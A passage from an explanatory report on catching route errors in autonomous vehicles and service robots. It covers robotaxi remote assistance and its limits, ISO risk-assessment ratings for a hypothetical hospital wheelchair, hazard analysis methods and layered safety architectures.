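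Zoox requires an employee to confirm a stop, which will filter out many mistaken requests but also delays riders who are right. If confirmation takes 30 seconds, the car travels another quarter of a mile at 30 mph and more than half a mile at 65 mph. Waymo's arrangement seems better because the car starts looking for a safe place to stop as soon as the rider asks, without waiting for an employee. The rider can cancel, and an employee may call in the meantime, so a mistaken request usually causes only a short delay.

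## What can remote staff see and correct?

Riders can call remote support staff to report a possible problem, and a driverless car can contact remote staff itself when its software can't interpret what is ahead. What these employees can do about a wrong route depends on their job and on whether anything prompts them to look at the car.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote staff may monitor a vehicle, advise it (remote assistance) or control its motion (remote driving). *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) adds remote intervention, a brief command that overrides the vehicle without steering it. For example, an employee might order a safe stop or allow a stopped car to set off again.

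Shi and colleagues divide the car's software into sensing, planning and acting, and distinguish assistance from driving by which part receives the employee's input. The employee is assisting if the input goes into sensing ("that object is a shadow") or planning ("use the left lane"), and driving if it goes straight to the steering or brakes. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment, so someone could turn a steering wheel and still only be assisting if the software treats the movement as a hint about whether to go around an object.

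In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their answers describe some staff who only assist vehicles and others who can also drive them. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Nobody can steer an Aurora truck remotely. Tesla told the senator that its staff also mostly assist, but that as a last resort they can take over a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

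Shi and colleagues don't count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because people monitor effectively only when they know what they are looking for. Wrong routes are therefore hard to monitor for. An employee can watch for a collision or a stopped car, but a car on a wrong route looks like any other car in traffic.

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the fleet manager chooses routes. If a vehicle behaves unexpectedly, the manager asks a remote operator to examine it, even if the vehicle has reported no problem. The manager is therefore most likely to catch a route error that the vehicle hasn't detected. Wolf and colleagues separate the two jobs partly because Dix and colleagues argue that one person can't support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, since building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. The framework is based on earlier literature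 and expert discussions, and it still needs testing on real roads.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) illustrates remote assistance with a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane they close, so it sends a question, which Waymo's system passes to an available agent trained for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see how the scene developed. The agent then answers, for example, that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases, the agent can instruct the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

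The car's software compares the agent's advice with current sensor data, and can use it, wait or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time between request and answer as "a matter of seconds". Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

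This process gives the agent a good view of the next hundred metres or so and little reason to think about anything else. The cameras show the cones, but not that a bridge is closed two miles ahead or that the passenger wanted a different hospital.

### Waymo's staff and the other companies

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in mid-February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. About half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad.

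Waymo says its remote agents give advice only when a car's software requests it, and are "not passively monitoring" cars to see when to step in. It rejects comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's account is plausible given its staffing figures. About 400,000 rides a week is roughly 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent on duty, which is an average of 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride. Agents spend some of that time handling collisions, dealing with the police and checking whether cabins are clean.

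*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' answers. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. The table combines the delays in the report with details from the companies' letters.

| Company | Can staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
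| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | At 2 mph, but only in training so far | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

The senator's office is worried about the delays, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Differences in delay between companies hardly matter for wrong routes, because a car at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, while the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene. Knowledge of American roads may matter more. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine rather than American driving licences,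 although Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve.

The letters also show that companies equip their staff differently to deal with a wrong route. Tesla's employees can change a car's destination or waypoints, so they could fix many route errors within seconds. But they can't connect to cars at will to look for wrong routes, because the company's software assigns them to cars in a queue of help requests. Zoox says its staff monitor its robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Motional's agents can't see or hear inside the cabin, so they wouldn't notice a passenger protesting about a wrong turn.

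### Errors that raise no request

In the six-junction town, the car's software registers no uncertainty about its route through the closed road, so it sends no request and no agent looks at the car. If the cameras later detect the barrier and the software registers uncertainty about what to do, it sends a request, and an agent can help the car turn around. A fleet manager can mark the road as closed for every other car. Remote assistance handles this kind of problem well, since only one car is delayed, and only by a few minutes.

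If the software mistakes the barrier for something harmless, it doesn't request help and the car drives in. Something like this may have happened in Denver in September 2026, when a Waymo car drove through a pedestrian-only farmers market as vendors were setting up. Another tried to drive through a construction zone days later, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). KUNC doesn't report whether either car requested help. The agents had no reason to look at a car that didn't, and their help failed for any car that did.

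A car on its way to the wrong hospital may never send remote staff a request, because every street on the way is clear. Waymo says its software sometimes requests advice even when it could confidently proceed, which should catch some errors that a system would miss if it requested advice only when unsure. But the software does this only in situations it classes as ambiguous, which don't include driving on a clear road to the wrong place.

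Detecting a wrong route is therefore up to the passenger, who can call support, or to automatic monitoring that compares the trip with something other than the car's own plan. But robotaxis also drive empty between rides. The Waymo car that drove on into possible flood water had nobody inside, so without automatic monitoring, only bystanders could have noticed the danger.

### How many vehicles could one person watch?

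A company could tell its agents to look at cars that haven't requested help. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for their estimate of how many machines one person can handle. The simplest version divides the time a vehicle can be left alone by the time each interaction takes. Some versions add one, for the vehicle that currently has the person's attention. If a car can run for ten minutes without attention and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the simplest version gives 20 cars per person.

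Waymo's February figures work out to about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. An agent who checked each of those cars for 10 seconds would return to the same car about every 7 minutes. This is only a thought experiment, because Waymo's agents do not check cars in rotation or have a fixed group of cars. Some agents also do other work, and some of the 3,000 vehicles are off the road at any given time.

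At 30 mph, a car covers about 3.6 miles between checks. In the six-junction town, the trip from A to B takes four minutes, so the chance of a check during the trip is about 56% (240 ÷ 430). The agent would then have ten seconds to notice that a car driving normally is heading for a closure. If the agent's screen shows the same outdated map, the check will not catch the error.

Looking at each car once a minute would reduce the fan-out to 6 cars per agent. Waymo would then need 500 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, about seven times as many as it had. The agents would also be doing monotonous watching, which people do badly after half an hour.

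Checking every route once, before the ride, would take far less work. At 30 seconds per route, 2,400 rides an hour would occupy 20 agents on average, and more at busy times. A large company could afford that, but the checks would help only if the agents had more recent information about closures than the planner. The work would also be dull if wrong routes are rare.

The calculation is different for agents' actual work, because the cars' software determines when to request help. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 180, and an agent with 43 cars is busy less than a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, since the companies won't disclose the real ones. The average workload can also be misleading, because requests may arrive together. Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put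 out the traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). If 43 cars send the same question at once and one agent takes 20 seconds to answer each, the last car waits more than 14 minutes.

A bill in Washington, D.C. would let the city's regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). More staff would shorten the queue when many cars request help at once, but a ratio alone wouldn't make anyone check a car that hasn't requested help.

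### Experiments with remote operators

Fan-out assumes that a person gives every vehicle the same quality of attention. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how well people cope with several vehicles at once. They had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works. One to four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points, or picked one of up to three paths that the system suggested.

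Participants missed more requests as the number of cars increased, and left each car waiting longer. Their average effort rating rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The cars also strayed 17% to 34% further from the middle of the lane, depending on the number of requests. Participants mostly watched the car they were guiding and hardly looked at the list of waiting requests. The researchers did not directly measure situation awareness, but this pattern suggests that people lose track of the other cars while they help one.

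The participants were aged 18 to 28, with no experience of remote work with vehicles and only a short introduction, so trained agents would probably do better. But the simulation had no network delays, and all the cars were at the same road works, while a real agent may have to understand a new street with every request.

Picking a suggested path led to the fewest missed requests and the least effort, and participants preferred it. Motional's cars already do something similar, proposing a plan that the agent can approve or replace. But none of this shows that people would notice if all the suggested paths were bad. The airline pilots who received a computer's suggested route tended to accept it, and an agent with three more cars waiting has even less time to think of an alternative.

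Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events. Participants complained that they lacked the information to control a truck properly, wanted a view all the way around it, and weren't sure when it could drive itself again. So they had trouble with situation awareness even when they knew from an event which truck to look at.

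Remote driving is even harder, because the person must understand the scene before the vehicle reaches it. Cummings and colleagues, cited in the ROADS paper, argue that expecting a remote operator to take over at high speed within seconds is unsafe. That limits remote driving to cars that have pulled over or are moving at less than 10 mph, which is also Tesla's limit. A remote driver can therefore help a car that has stopped on a wrong route, but not one still travelling at 40 mph.

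### A wrong answer in Austin

Even when a car requests help, the answer can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

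Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

The car was on the right road, so this was not a route error. It matters here because the software replaced its correct decision with a wrong human answer. The car had already stopped and would have been safer if nobody had replied.

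All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office sees the Austin event as a reason to doubt that. One possible explanation is that software can check some kinds of advice better than others. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But the software asks whether a bus has active signals because it can't tell, so it has little to check the answer against. The same would apply if it asked whether a road is closed. If the car had correctly flagged a possible closure and an agent wrongly answered "no", the route error would go undetected.

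The reason for the agent's mistake is still unknown. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so the overseas centres were not to blame. Delay also seems unlikely, since the car was standing still and the stop arms were out when the car set off. It is at least as plausible that the agent looked too quickly. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and other drivers were passing the bus.

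Lung and Carlson report that by January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents of Waymo cars failing to stop properly for its buses. It isn't clear how many involved an agent. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator opened a further inquiry in November, covering 2,895 vehicles.

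Agents also get things right. After a Waymo car hit a student who had run into the road in Santa Monica, an agent in the same Michigan town called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The student had minor injuries. The car had already stopped, and the agent knew what the problem was.

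### Adviser or driver?

Waymo says the agents only advise the software, which makes every driving decision and can reject their advice. It told Markey that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had checked in 2025 that the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks this misses the point. He argues that if a car can't identify the colour of a traffic light and a person does it instead, that person has done part of the driving. He says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo calls the agent's information "just one additional input", and Koopman replies that a modern car's accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. He suggests the car might count as Level 2 while it waits for help, because it then depends on a person.

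Under Shi and colleagues' definition, Waymo is right to call the Austin agent's answer assistance, because the answer went into the sensing part of the software. The comparison with Level 2 also seems strained, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake, while the agent answers one question and moves on. But Koopman is right about the effect, since the waiting car went after the agent said "No". He argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, and a definition can't settle that.

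A company could make the combination safer by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus or enter a possibly closed road, because someone may get hurt if that answer is wrong. Answers that hold the car back would not need confirmation, since wrongly saying that a bus has active signals or a road is closed only loses the car a little time. The second agent would help less if both agents looked at the same unclear picture.

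## How does service robot risk assessment count on people to avoid harm?

Before a robot carries anyone, its manufacturer has to do a risk assessment to decide which dangers need a technical safeguard and which people can avoid themselves. If the engineers assume that a passenger would notice a wrong route and press the stop button, they may fit a less reliable safeguard than they otherwise would.

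Suppose an autonomous wheelchair from a hospital's fleet is taking a passenger from a ward to the X-ray department at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. Builders have closed the usual corridor, so the planner chooses a service corridor that, according to its map, ends in a ramp. The hospital replaced the ramp with stairs last month, but nobody updated the map. A door next to the stairs opens onto a loading bay with a drop of more than a metre.

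### From the hazard to the risk that remains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the general procedure in ISO 12100, its basic standard for machine safety. Engineers first define what the machine is for, who will use it and where. They then carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the machine could cause harm. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether people can avoid the harm once it does.

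If the risk is too high, the engineers reduce it in a fixed order. They start with the design, for example by allowing the wheelchairs only into parts of the building without stairs. Next they add safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the chair at an edge. Warnings and instructions come last, for risks the other measures can't deal with. Then they estimate the risk again and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

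The estimated risk can depend heavily on what engineers assume about passengers. Suppose the chairs make 50,000 trips a year, and 1 trip in 5,000 leads to the top of the stairs, or 10 trips a year. If the edge sensor stops the chair 99% of the time, a chair will go over the edge about once in ten years. If the engineers also assume that 70% of passengers would stop the chair in time when the sensor fails, the estimate drops to about one fall in 33 years. Without help from passengers, the sensor would have to work 99.7% of the time to achieve the same result.

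The engineers may also count the same passenger twice, first as someone who can avoid the harm and then as someone who will follow the instruction to press the button, although a sleeping passenger will do neither.

### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 applies this procedure to service robots, which perform useful tasks for people outside industrial production. The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch things, robots that support the body, and person carriers. It is meant for users "irrespective of age or capability", so a manufacturer can't simply assume that the user is an alert adult.

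Whether the standard covers the hospital wheelchair depends on what the chair is for, because ISO's (2019) guidance on applying the standard classifies robots by their intended use. A chair that carries tired visitors across the building is a person carrier, but one that compensates for a patient's disability is a medical robot, which has its own standards. A hospital that wants the same chair to do both jobs should consider both sets of standards.

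The guidance is clear about who answers for a wrong decision. ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and that a user who operates it as intended is not responsible for the resulting harm. The manufacturer must therefore judge which decisions the robot can make by itself without unacceptable risk. This fits awkwardly with the risk estimate, in which the manufacturer may assume that the same user will prevent the harm. (Who is liable in law is a separate question, which safety cases and legislation deal with.)

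The guidance also describes a semi-autonomous person carrier that avoids obstacles and keeps its balance while the rider controls the general direction. The rider still chooses the route, and would have to steer toward the stairs to reach them. A fully autonomous chair plans the route itself, so assessors need another reason to believe it won't go to the stairs.

A second edition of the standard is well advanced, but it may be less useful to passengers. According to the draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the committee removed the clauses on person carriers, and the document has no requirements for transporting people. It has separate clauses on autonomous decisions and on localisation and navigation, each covering safe design, safeguards, information for users, and testing. If the final edition keeps the exclusion of person carriers, these clauses will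 not cover a robot that takes a passenger to the wrong floor, even though they would cover a meal-delivery robot that made the same mistake.

ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained the published one.

### Asking how a route could go wrong

Engineers often search for hazards with a list of guidewords, applying each word to each task and asking what would happen. The University of York developed a version for computer systems called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), based on an older method from the chemical industry. It has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) uses a form that splits wrong values into coarse errors (impossible values) and subtle errors (possible but incorrect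 values).

Here is how the guidewords might apply to the wheelchair's task of following a route to the X-ray department.

| Guideword | What goes wrong | Where the chair ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Staff close a corridor, but the planner sends no new route | Waiting at a closed door |
| Commission | A trolley blocks the way for a few seconds, and the planner sends an unnecessary detour | In the service corridor |
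| Early | The chair turns left one door too soon | In a stairwell |
| Late | A corrected route arrives after the last place to turn round | At the top of the stairs |
| Wrong value (coarse) | The destination is on floor 47 of a six-storey building | Still on the ward, if the software rejects it |
| Wrong value (subtle) | The map lists the staircase as a ramp | At the top of the stairs, with no warning |

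The team then records the possible causes and effects of each deviation and any existing safeguards. A passenger's chance of preventing harm varies widely between deviations, so "passenger presses stop" is not an equally good safeguard against all of them. A passenger waiting at a closed door can see that something is wrong and has plenty of time to act. With the subtle map error, the passenger is travelling along an ordinary corridor while the screen shows the chair exactly on its route, and has no sign of the error until the stairs come into view.

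### What a robot waiter revealed

Guidewords help only with the tasks and surroundings that the team thinks to include. Dogramadzi and colleagues discovered this in 2011, when they applied SHARD to the design of a robot that would take drinks orders and fetch the drinks from a bar. They worked through parts of the design in six sessions and found the kinds of failure they expected, such as the arm knocking over other drinks or the gripper dropping a cup.

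However, the team kept turning from the robot's faults to the things it might meet. If the robot crossed the room too fast, they couldn't say how serious that was without knowing whether it would hit a chair or a child. The guidewords didn't help, because they applied to the robot's internal workings. The only outside objects on the list were the ones the robot needed for its job. The researchers worried that a manufacturer might see a neat set of guidewords and believe the analysis was complete when it wasn't.

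The robot waiter's specification also assumed a single-storey building with no stairs. That is reasonable for a design exercise, but a wheelchair analysis based on the same assumption would leave out a fall down the stairs, the worst thing that could happen to the passenger.

Dogramadzi and colleagues distinguish mission tasks from non-mission tasks. Mission tasks make up the robot's job, such as collecting a passenger and travelling to the X-ray department. Non-mission tasks keep the robot ready for work and prevent accidents in situations that are foreseeable but uncommon. Staying away from an open loading bay is a non-mission task, since nobody sends the wheelchair there on purpose. They suggest that non-mission tasks may make up most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do.

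### Surveying the building

In their Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, analysts first sort everything the robot could encounter into three categories, then ask how each encounter could cause harm. Environmental features include types of area, floor surfaces and lighting. Obstacles and simple objects are sorted by shape, because that is roughly how a robot's sensors perceive them, so the edge of a staircase counts as a line and a spill as a surface. Agents are things that move with a purpose, including people, animals and other robots.

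In the hospital, analysts doing this survey would go down the service corridor even if no planned trip went that way. They would find the stairs, the loading bay, the door between them, and the porters who prop it open. The survey depends on someone going to look, or at least knowing the building well.

The trials of the method were small. At a workshop in September 2011, a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They listed spilled water, broken glass and doorsteps as hazards, and noticed that if the robot slipped on the floor, it could also lose track of its position. They classed this as a loss of function, which is reasonable for a robot that carries drinks, but the same error in a robotic wheelchair could take the passenger onto stairs.

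Another group considered a search-and-rescue robot that might drive over a vertical drop. The group's suggestions included sensors mounted high on the robot and an explosive bolt to anchor it before it fell. But nobody involved had enough rescue experience to say confidently whether they had found the important hazards. Participants also had trouble with the worksheet, and the waiter group ignored one of its columns.

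The trial closest to the wheelchair was a student's 2012 study of a guide robot for a care home. The robot would lead elderly residents along planned paths on a stored map while they rested a hand on top of it. In the staircase worksheet, the robot fails to notice the stairs or mistakes them for a wall, and could then fall or hit the resident. The student proposed a care home without stairs, a baby gate, a sensor pointing at the floor, an automatic stop and, last, training the user to notice that the robot can't climb stairs.

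These trials are fairly good evidence that the survey gets people to think about hazards they might have overlooked, as participants said. There is little evidence that it finds most of them. The student compiled the care-home list without surveying a care home, no trial completed a full analysis, and the researchers didn't compare how many real hazards each method found.

### When there is nobody to rely on

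Dogramadzi and colleagues define an autonomous system as one with no human control or supervision. They call a system automatic if it performs only its mission tasks and people either supervise it or keep unexpected things out of its way. Their examples of automatic systems include driverless railways, whose tracks the public can't easily enter.

Engineers who follow this definition can't write "a porter will intervene" next to any hazard of an autonomous wheelchair. They have to find a technical measure, change the building or accept that the chair isn't autonomous. Even the care-home worksheet doesn't fully follow the definition, because it relies on the resident knowing about the stairs.

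ISO's draft uses a looser definition, under which a robot is in autonomous mode if it accomplishes its mission "without direct human intervention". This still allows someone to watch it, so two engineers could both call the wheelchair autonomous while only one was counting on a porter to watch it. It would be safer for the assessment to specify who that person is, what signal they would see and how much time they would have to respond.

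### Rating a person's chance of avoiding harm

ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard for control systems that perform safety functions, turns the assumption about people into a formal rating. ISO bases its service robot requirements on this approach and includes a separate step for deciding whether people can avoid the harm. Engineers answer questions about severity, exposure and avoidance, and their answers determine the required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). These are the levels for a hazard that could cause serious injury.

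| Exposure to the hazard | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or short | c | d |
| Frequent or long | d | e |

A fall down the stairs is serious, and passengers rarely come near the service stairs, so the top row applies. The edge sensor and the brakes it controls need level c if a passenger could avoid the fall, and level d if not.

At level c, a safety function may fail dangerously up to 3 times in a million hours of operation, while at level d the limit is once in a million hours. Suppose the hospital's 20 wheelchairs each run for 3,000 hours a year. At these limits, the fleet would have a dangerous sensor or brake failure about every 6 years with level c and every 17 years with level d. (Such a failure causes a fall only if a chair is also heading for the stairs.)

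The factor of three gives a rough idea of how often people would have to avoid the harm to justify the favourable rating. If they avoid it two times out of three, three failures with their help cause as many injuries as one failure without it. The standard doesn't derive the levels this way, and a higher level often also requires more self-checking or duplicate parts. Still, two out of three is more than the 31% chance of a passenger correcting a route in the earlier invented example, which combined the probabilities of four fairly likely steps.

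ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, uses percentages to express how likely people are to avoid harm once a failure has occurred. Engineers rate this likelihood, called controllability, along with severity and exposure. The people considered can include passengers and others nearby as well as the driver. The three ratings determine a safety integrity level from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The table shows the levels for a failure that could kill someone in a very common driving situation.

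| Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| Less than 90% | C3 | D |

ISO 26262 does not cover the hospital wheelchair, but the percentages are a useful test of what engineers mean when they say a passenger can avoid harm.

### Could a passenger justify the favourable rating?

The favourable rating is most plausible for an alert visitor in a slow chair with a large stop button. If the stairs come into view 5 metres ahead and the chair needs half a metre to stop, a visitor moving at 1 metre per second has 4.5 seconds to act. At half that speed, they would have at least 9 seconds. Many people could react in that time, so "avoidance possible" seems defensible for this visitor.

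Harm is harder to avoid at the loading bay. If the door opens automatically and the drop is visible only from 2 metres away, the visitor has about 1.5 seconds to see the edge, realise that the chair won't stop and press the button. Some visitors would manage this, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

The percentages in ISO 26262 are harder still to reach. Correcting a wrong route takes four steps, from noticing the deviation to acting in time. If each step is equally likely to succeed, each needs a success rate of about 97.4% for the whole sequence to reach 90%, and about 99.7% for it to reach 99%. If 11% of passengers are asleep, sedated or unable to reach the button, the overall success rate can't exceed 89%.

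The experiments on people checking routes don't support such high figures. In the convoy simulation, even the best group of supervisors accepted 19% of the wrong route changes.

A manufacturer could test passengers directly. If 29 randomly chosen passengers were on a wrong route and all 29 stopped the vehicle in time, this would be good evidence that at least 90% of passengers can do so, because a rate of 90% or lower would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Showing 99% the same way would take 299 passengers without a failure. The sample would have to include tired people and people looking at their phones, and none of them could know what the test was about. Under these conditions, even 29 successes in a row would be unlikely.

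The favourable rating is easiest to justify when a passenger is taken to the wrong department, because most passengers will eventually notice. But arriving there seldom injures anyone, so the required level would be low even without it.

A manufacturer might limit the chair to alert adults and rate it for them, but ISO expects a risk assessment to include reasonably foreseeable misuse. On a busy afternoon, a nurse could easily put a drowsy patient in the nearest free chair. Nurses and porters may be around to stop the chair, but the rating also has to hold at three in the morning, when the service corridor is probably empty.

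### Harm when nothing has broken

Performance levels and controllability classes help engineers decide how reliable a safety function must be, but not whether it can do its job when it has no faults. In the hospital, the planner calculates correctly, and the brakes and edge sensor have no faults. But if the designers tested the sensor only on well-lit steps, it may not recognise a dark staircase with a patterned floor at the top. A second identical sensor would protect against the first one breaking, but it would miss the same stairs.

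ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem in road vehicles, where harm comes from limitations in the intended design or from foreseeable misuse rather than from a malfunction. The car with the outdated map in the six-junction town is a clear example. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing.

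A survey of the building would help with the same task indoors by adding the loading bay to the known hazards, but it couldn't identify a staircase that the hospital will build next month. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that listing every interaction by hand will become too expensive as robots do more jobs in more places, and think robots will eventually have to identify new hazards themselves. Until then, the hospital could require somebody to update the map before builders start work.

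Harm can also come from the way people and a machine interact, even when the machine works correctly. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a research robot whose two arms hold up patients too weak to stay in position for a breast X-ray. They worked with radiographers, robot engineers and lawyers to apply the SHARD guidewords to each stage of the procedure. They then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

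Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without checking the safety margins, or a patient might move before the robot had let go. The finding partly reflects the method, because the second analysis looked only at human actions, but the SHARD analysis, which also looked at the machine, found many timing problems too. The study used a model of the procedure rather than a robot in clinical use, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

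The same could happen to the wheelchair. Suppose a porter pushes the paused chair three metres down the corridor to let a bed pass. When the passenger presses "continue", the chair resumes from its old position estimate and turns into the stairwell. Both people acted naturally, and each might assume that the other had checked.

Stefanakos and colleagues used their findings to tighten all 19 of the robot's original requirements and add 8 more. After an interruption, MammoBot must recheck the patient's posture, its planned movement and the patient's readiness before it continues. Similarly, the wheelchair would have to find its position again before it moved off. A single button press must not start a movement or an X-ray, but a request to stop must always work. These changes seem more promising than another warning label because they work even if the person acts at the wrong moment. They also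 provide a model for the technical safety layers that can block an unsafe action even if nobody notices it.

### Passengers with dementia

A hospital wheelchair will sometimes carry people with dementia, and the usual assumptions about passengers fit them badly. A passenger may understand how to stop the chair when a nurse explains it but forget by the time they reach the lift. Some people in the early stages could stop the chair as well as anyone, but the chair usually can't distinguish them from those who couldn't.

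These methods only partly allow for differences in people's ability to avoid harm. The care-home study lists differences in residents' attention, hearing, balance and walking speed, but not in memory. It proposes training users about the stairs, but this would fail for residents with poor memory, who most need a guide. In its draft, ISO warns manufacturers that some of the standard data on human movement may not suit elderly people and children, but better data on reaction speed wouldn't help a passenger who has forgotten what the button is for.

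Stefanakos and colleagues list cognitive limitations as a common source of user error. One of their new requirements is that patients confirm they have understood a critical instruction before the procedure continues. This is sensible for most patients, but a person with dementia may say yes out of politeness, so the answer is weak evidence that they will know what to do five minutes later.

If such passengers may use the chair, its engineers should rate avoidance as "scarcely possible" and require level d for the edge sensor and brakes. They should still provide a stop button, because a passenger who is frightened or in pain needs one whether or not the route is right. But if the chair stops at the top of the stairs and waits for staff, a confused passenger may get up and walk toward the edge. It would be better for the chair to stop well before the stairs and call someone at once.

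The hospital could also send an escort. This would restore a human check if the escort knows the building and isn't also guiding two other chairs. But every trip would then need a member of staff, which the hospital probably bought the wheelchairs to avoid.

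## Which route errors can layered control catch without a person?

If a hospital can't count on passengers to stop an autonomous wheelchair on a wrong route, the chair's software has to do it. Engineers usually divide that software into layers. A planner chooses the route, an execution layer carries it out step by step, and a fast reactive layer keeps the chair from hitting people and trolleys. Some robots also have a safety layer, separate from the planner, that can block or stop unsafe actions.

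### From Brooks's layers to a separate veto

Gat (1998) reports in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's software into sensing, planning and execution. Information passed through these parts in a chain, so the robot needed all three before it could do anything. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed stacking complete abilities instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders around, level 2 heads for places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. Engineers debug level 0 thoroughly and then never alter it. The lower levels keep running under the higher ones, and still produce sensible movements if a higher level produces nothing in time.

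Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher level can take over from a lower one by suppressing its outputs. A safety layer needs the opposite arrangement, in which the most cautious part of the software can override the rest. Brooks also put noticing changes in the surroundings at level 4, one above route planning. A robot with only levels 0 to 3 might therefore avoid every obstacle and still plan with an outdated map.

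*An Architecture for Autonomy* describes a three-level design developed by LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse. The decision level plans and supervises, the execution level controls how the robot carries out the plan, and the functional level processes sensor data and drives the motors. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) explains that the execution level also checks whether a decision could cause a fault and, if so, withholds it from the functional level. This check only works against faults that the engineers have described in advance.

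Developers can now give an existing robot a monitor that vetoes commands. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes one for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. On a mobile robot with an arm, the monitor rejected new arm and gripper commands that conflicted with earlier ones, while the robot continued to navigate. The researchers didn't have to change the underlying software.

### Turning hazards into rules

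Woodman and colleagues wanted to derive the safety layer directly from the hazard analysis. They break the robot's job into its simplest tasks and look for hazards in each, using guidewords and a checklist of things the robot might meet, such as glass walkways or children who climb on it. Every unacceptable risk leads to a safety requirement. If software can enforce the requirement, the engineers write it as a rule called a safety policy. A typical policy stops the robot from driving forward if the nearest obstacle is less than 200 millimetres away.

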